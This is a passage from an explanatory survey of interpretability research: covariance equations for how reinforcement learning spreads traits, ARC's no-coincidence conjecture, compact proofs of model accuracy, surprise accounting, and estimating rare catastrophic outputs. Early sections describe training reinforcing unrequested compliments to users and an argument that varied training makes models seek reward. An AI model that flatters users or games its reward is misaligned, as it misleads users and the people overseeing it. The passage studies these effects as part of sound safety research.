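where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and c is a constant that depends on the training method. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait earn more than average. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and four of them end with a compliment to the user. Three of those four earn a reward of 1, as do two of the other six. The rest earn 0:

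- The average product of trait and reward is 3/10 = 0.3.
- The product of their averages is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
- The covariance is the difference, 0.1.
- The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so the trait grows by 0.2c.

Compliments become more common even if the grader checks only whether the answer is correct. The equation is an approximation because all answers come from the same weights, so an update for one prompt also affects the answers to other prompts.

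An equation like this can account for a change step by step as training goes on. Forecasting an entire training run is harder, because the covariance itself changes as the model does. Reward is easier to forecast. Its covariance with itself is its variance, σ², so under the equation it rises at a rate proportional to σ. It rises quickly while some answers succeed and others fail, and stops rising when all of them earn the same reward.

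*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests this forecast on 318 runs. It estimates the constant from a single training run, then uses measurements of the model from before reinforcement learning to predict how much each part of the reward will rise. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the forecasts accounted for about 62% of the variation. The report also found that the model from before reinforcement learning gave some indication of later safety-relevant behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behaviour was.

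Training is designed to increase rewards, but it is harder to predict how a model will pursue them. *Physics of RL*, a post on an online forum, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get rewarded, instead of learning separate habits that happen to earn rewards. The idea is that a trick for one kind of task is reinforced only on that task, while reward-seeking may earn rewards on all of them.

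A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than each task's trick, and every training step doubles the odds of whatever works on that step's task. After 20 steps on a single task, both the trick and reward-seeking have doubled 20 times, so reward-seeking is still a thousand times rarer. If the 20 steps are spread evenly over ten tasks, each trick doubles only twice, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any one trick. This example illustrates the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it, because real strategies don't all work equally well.

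Agents often pursue unintended goals in situations outside their training, and there was no principled account of how an agent's training history determines which ones. To study this, Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 different training histories, and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

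Like Snell and colleagues' forecasts of abilities, these equations work only for traits that someone has thought to measure, and even then the sample may be too small. If none of the ten answers in the example had contained a compliment, the covariance would have been zero, and the equation would have predicted no change.

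## Whether every surprising regularity has an explanation

Claims such as "this network never compliments the user" or "it gets 99.9% of questions right" cover every possible input, so ten answers can't establish them. They still follow from the network's arithmetic, because someone could in principle run every input and count the results. Doing so would show that the pattern holds but not why, and there might be no further explanation. Researchers disagree about whether a striking pattern can be a brute fact of this kind or whether something in the network's structure always explains it.

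### Coincidences too large for luck

Mathematicians are confident of many things they can't prove, such as that the digit 3 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. The mathematician Timothy Gowers traces this confidence to a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits were 3s, there should be an explanation, and nobody sees any sign of one.

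A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why this should be true, but as of 2025 they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits whose gates can all run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

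To see how unlikely this is, suppose that a circuit scrambles its inputs at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. If we treat the outputs as independent, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ)

| n | Inputs ending in n zeros | Chance for each input | Expected outputs ending in n zeros | Chance of none |
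|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1 in 4 | 4 | about 1% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 32 | 32 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |

A chance of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ doesn't rule out luck if there are enough circuits. ARC suggests a layout with n² layers of n gates, in which each gate is one of the 40,320 possible reversible gates on three bits. For n = 10, this allows more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ circuits, so many could have property P by luck. But as n increases, the chance, exp(−2ⁿ), shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20, the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one to have property P by luck.

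Some circuits do have property P. One flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains why, and that a short text can point out this structure. In the exact version, ARC conjectures that there is a program that reads a circuit together with a text called the advice. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The program's running time and the length of the advice may grow no faster than a power of the circuit's size.

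The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. We would expect one such output, and the chance of none is about 37%. Once someone points this out, the property would no longer be very surprising, so the program should accept the circuit. It will therefore also accept many such circuits that lack the property.

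The conjecture needs this leniency because if the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is the claim that if solutions to a problem are easy to check, there is also a short proof whenever no solution exists. Neither ARC nor most complexity theorists believe it.

### Arguments against the conjecture

One defender of ARC's conjecture acknowledges, in the discussion under *A computational no coincidence principle*, that many theoretical computer scientists also think it is false. A critic in the same discussion appeals to computational irreducibility, arguing that most true statements are arbitrary and have no explanation beyond the fact that someone checked them. The critic's example is a cellular automaton that takes 15,000 bits to specify and hasn't stopped after 15,000 steps.

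ARC's side replied that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to occur by chance in any of the possible cases. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases, and about ten of them will show a one-in-a-hundred coincidence for no reason. By this standard, there need not be any explanation for why the R pentomino stops after 1,103 steps other than the steps themselves. The reply seems right, and it makes the conjecture compatible with a great deal of irreducibility.

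The critic also cites the logician Kurt Gödel's result that some provable statements have only absurdly long proofs. Any checking program has limits, even if it accepts informal reasons, so a circuit might have property P for a reason that no short advice could convey to the program. ARC's side answered that the program only has to tell such circuits apart from random ones. This makes the task easier but doesn't show that the program would recognize every circuit with the property. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

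Some attempts to settle the conjecture depended on details of its wording. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 for every input, but many random circuits do that anyway, and a program could detect it by trying a few inputs. A commenter noticed that if all the gates were Toffoli gates, a common reversible type, an input of all zeros would always give all zeros, so no circuit would have property P and the conjecture would be trivially true. Another commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample, because a proof that a family of circuits has the property could serve as the advice. This argument rules out only explicit counterexamples, so someone might still show that every checking program misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

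The conjecture requires only that a reason exists, not that anyone can find it, so hiding the reason doesn't refute it either. A programmer could conceal a circuit's structure so that only someone with a secret key could make sense of it, but the key could then serve as the advice.

There is limited direct evidence for the conjecture. ARC's researchers generated small circuits with property P and found that all of them had very obvious structure. Small circuits leave little room for anything subtle, so this is weak evidence about large ones. The post *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If so, refuting one of these versions would also count against the original conjecture or the assumption.

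Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step toward extending the conjecture from reversible circuits to neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Deep ReLU networks don't meet this condition because a ReLU never gives a negative number, so its average output is above zero, which makes the outputs for different inputs more correlated. By their formula, two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Subtracting about 0.4 from every ReLU's output brings the average to zero and removes the effect.

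In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They don't say whether they expect such coincidences always to have a reason. If such coincidences always do, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable traces in a network's structure. If not, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

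### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much an explanation of a particular network is worth by using it to prove how accurate the network is. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works.

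The networks had learned a simple procedure. They give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the numbers they attend to into the output. For the inputs 20, 23, 7 and 22, the number 23 gets about 76% of the attention, 22 gets 22%, and 20 gets 2%, so the output is 23.

Knowing this, Gross and colleagues could leave out most of the checking. Attention produces a weighted average of what the individual numbers contribute. If no smaller number can beat the maximum on its own, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. They therefore had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers in them. Other proofs saved more by replacing the network's weights with simpler approximations:

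| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the weights, with careful limits on the errors | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Approximate the weights, with crude limits on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

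The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. After that, shortening the proof even slightly loses a lot of accuracy, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to a score for even numbers and subtracts 3 for odd ones, while another part does the opposite. The two parts always add up to 0, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for −6. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, they had to allow for errors orders of magnitude larger than the real ones.

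They also compared proofs of the same length across the 151 networks. The more closely a network matched the simple description of its attention, the higher the accuracy they could prove. The method can therefore test an explanation as well as use one, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity together. A researcher can't pass the test by choosing favorable examples, since the guarantee covers every input.

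People have to write such proofs by hand for each network, so the proofs are limited to tiny networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity of several layers into a single set of features. The paper tests this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The proof gave meaningful guarantees within a single layer, but for the whole model the error terms were so large that it guaranteed nothing.

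For larger language models, even a modest guarantee about features is hard to get. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how features respond when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay among the top 20 under every such change. The features don't necessarily misrepresent the model, because part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced.

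### Measuring surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks proofs are the wrong goal for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including ones nobody has any reason to expect. ARC prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Estimates made this way can turn out to be wrong when someone finds more structure. For the networks that name the largest of four numbers, the heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did.

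Without a proof, researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's method, *surprise accounting*, adds the number of lucky guesses built into an explanation to how surprising the pattern remains for someone who accepts that explanation. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is as surprising as guessing one coin toss correctly.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that looks random but always outputs "true". Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The eight inputs can be set in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so without an explanation, getting "true" every time is as surprising as 256 heads in a row.

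| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is true in three cases out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and removes about 15 bits of surprise, so by itself the pattern hardly lowers the total. Together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. For any input, one of the halves must therefore output true, which leaves nothing more to explain.

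Under surprise accounting, a table of memorised answers can count as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. For the network that learned to add modulo 113, the method of going round circles would have a much lower total than a table of all 12,769 sums. But the table might be the best explanation of a network that had only memorised the sums.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

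A good explanation should also make it easier to find out how often a network does something rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that flags an AI model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. Someone who knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply the chances:

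10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three chances separately takes about three million runs of the model. Someone who knew nothing about its structure would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such output. But the shorter method works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and measuring each condition separately would not reveal the mistake.

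ARC's *matching sampling principle* generalises this idea to the claim that, for every kind of network, some method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as running random inputs and averaging the outputs, in the same amount of time. The method works from the network's structure, using the weights and an explanation at most roughly as long as the weights. To keep the explanation from containing the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

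Reasoning from structure rules out extrapolating from samples. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the method then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's method should count only those 100 inputs as 1 and leave the rest at 0, because nothing in the explanation connects them to the others. A poor explanation therefore leads to very inaccurate estimates, so the principle can hold only if a good explanation always exists. ARC hasn't formally defined reasoning from structure, which makes the principle hard to refute.

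### Averages without running a single input

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that such estimates are possible for feedforward networks with random weights, when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

The idea is easiest to see in a single unit. Suppose its two inputs are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and its weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum is then also normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. For such a sum, the average output of a ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π):

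5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

This gives the average over infinitely many inputs without running any of them. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal, and units that share inputs are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from normal. *Cumulant propagation* calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, leaving out any above a chosen order. Including more of them improves the estimate but takes more arithmetic.

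Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, it needed fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy over a huge range of budgets, in some cases over 100 times fewer. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that a version of the method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough, though only for a simpler class of activation functions than the ReLU. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and their current software does less well in running time because minor steps take up most of that time.

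Cumulant propagation was especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs. When an output had a chance of one in several hundred thousand, the method's typical error was less than 30%. Sampling with the same number of operations allowed only 5,695 runs, which would almost always have missed the output entirely.

But all of these networks were untrained. Random weights are a favourable case, because the many small dependencies between units tend to average out and the networks do nothing useful that needs explaining. Training selects weights because they work together. Wu and colleagues don't expect their method to work well on trained networks without changes, and think it would probably need a record of the training to find the relevant structure.

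Results for trained networks have been modest so far. In 2022, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues used averages and covariances to train small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues used their own estimates to train a very small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Nobody has shown that the method can estimate anything useful about a language model.

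Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that reasoning from structure can match any method of estimation, if it is also given the history of how the weights came about. They admit that this is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could work out how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing its moves, but they could not have calculated how often it would win.

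### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC and most interpretability researchers look for explanations meant for different readers. In 2025, the philosophers of interpretability Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi used the term *explanatory optimism* for the assumption that people can understand the explanations of what neural networks do. They argued that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it.

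Understanding a whole network is possible only if a readable explanation of all of it exists. Partial success requires much less. Anthropic's researchers found out how Claude chose some of its rhymes, although most of the model remained obscure. Whether optimism about finding explanations is justified depends on the network. It was justified for modular addition, but for only a minority of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers traced.

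ARC expects most of the structure in neural networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. It would accept an explanation that was as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, provided that an algorithm could use it to make good estimates. Such an explanation might be mechanistic, but a person couldn't use it. It would still be more useful than a copy of the weights, which is equally long, because it would save the algorithm work. A copy wouldn't enable the algorithm to estimate a one-in-10¹⁸ chance from three million runs.

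Experts have already accepted a proof far too long for anyone to read through. In November 2026, they certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis after a program had checked every step. ARC's explanations would not have that certainty, because they assume that parts are unrelated when nobody has found a connection. The main premise, that trained networks contain enough structure for an algorithm to exploit, also rests mostly on the no-coincidence principle and on results for untrained networks.

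Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that no set of readable rules can capture what makes language models valuable. Cheng reasons that if readable rules could fully describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. But expert systems are much weaker than language models.

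The argument assumes that any set of readable rules would be like the expert systems that failed. History shows only that the rules people wrote down were too weak. Rules that fully described a language model would by definition be exactly as capable as the model. In one sense we already have such rules, because each multiplication in a forward pass is a readable instruction, but there are far too many for a person to follow. If "readable" means that a person can grasp the whole set, then such rules probably don't exist for a large model because they would be too long, and the failure of expert systems is not further evidence for this.

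Cheng also argues that language and logic are discrete, while a network's variables are continuous and all depend on one another. But people routinely describe such systems with a few symbols. The Navier–Stokes equations fit on one line and describe the motion of every part of a fluid, and the sines and cosines in the modular addition network are continuous too. That network is also a counterexample to the claim that valuable abilities are unexplainable, because researchers have explained how it adds correctly and the explanation hasn't made the ability less useful.

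Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that supports a weaker claim, that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This fits the proofs about the largest of four numbers, in which shorter proofs guaranteed less. The theorem doesn't identify which inputs an explanation will get wrong, and they may not be the important ones. The well-known circuit in GPT-2 was almost always right about the model's correct answers and failed mainly on the model's rare mistakes. Those mistakes matter a great deal for safety but hardly at all for understanding how the model does the task.
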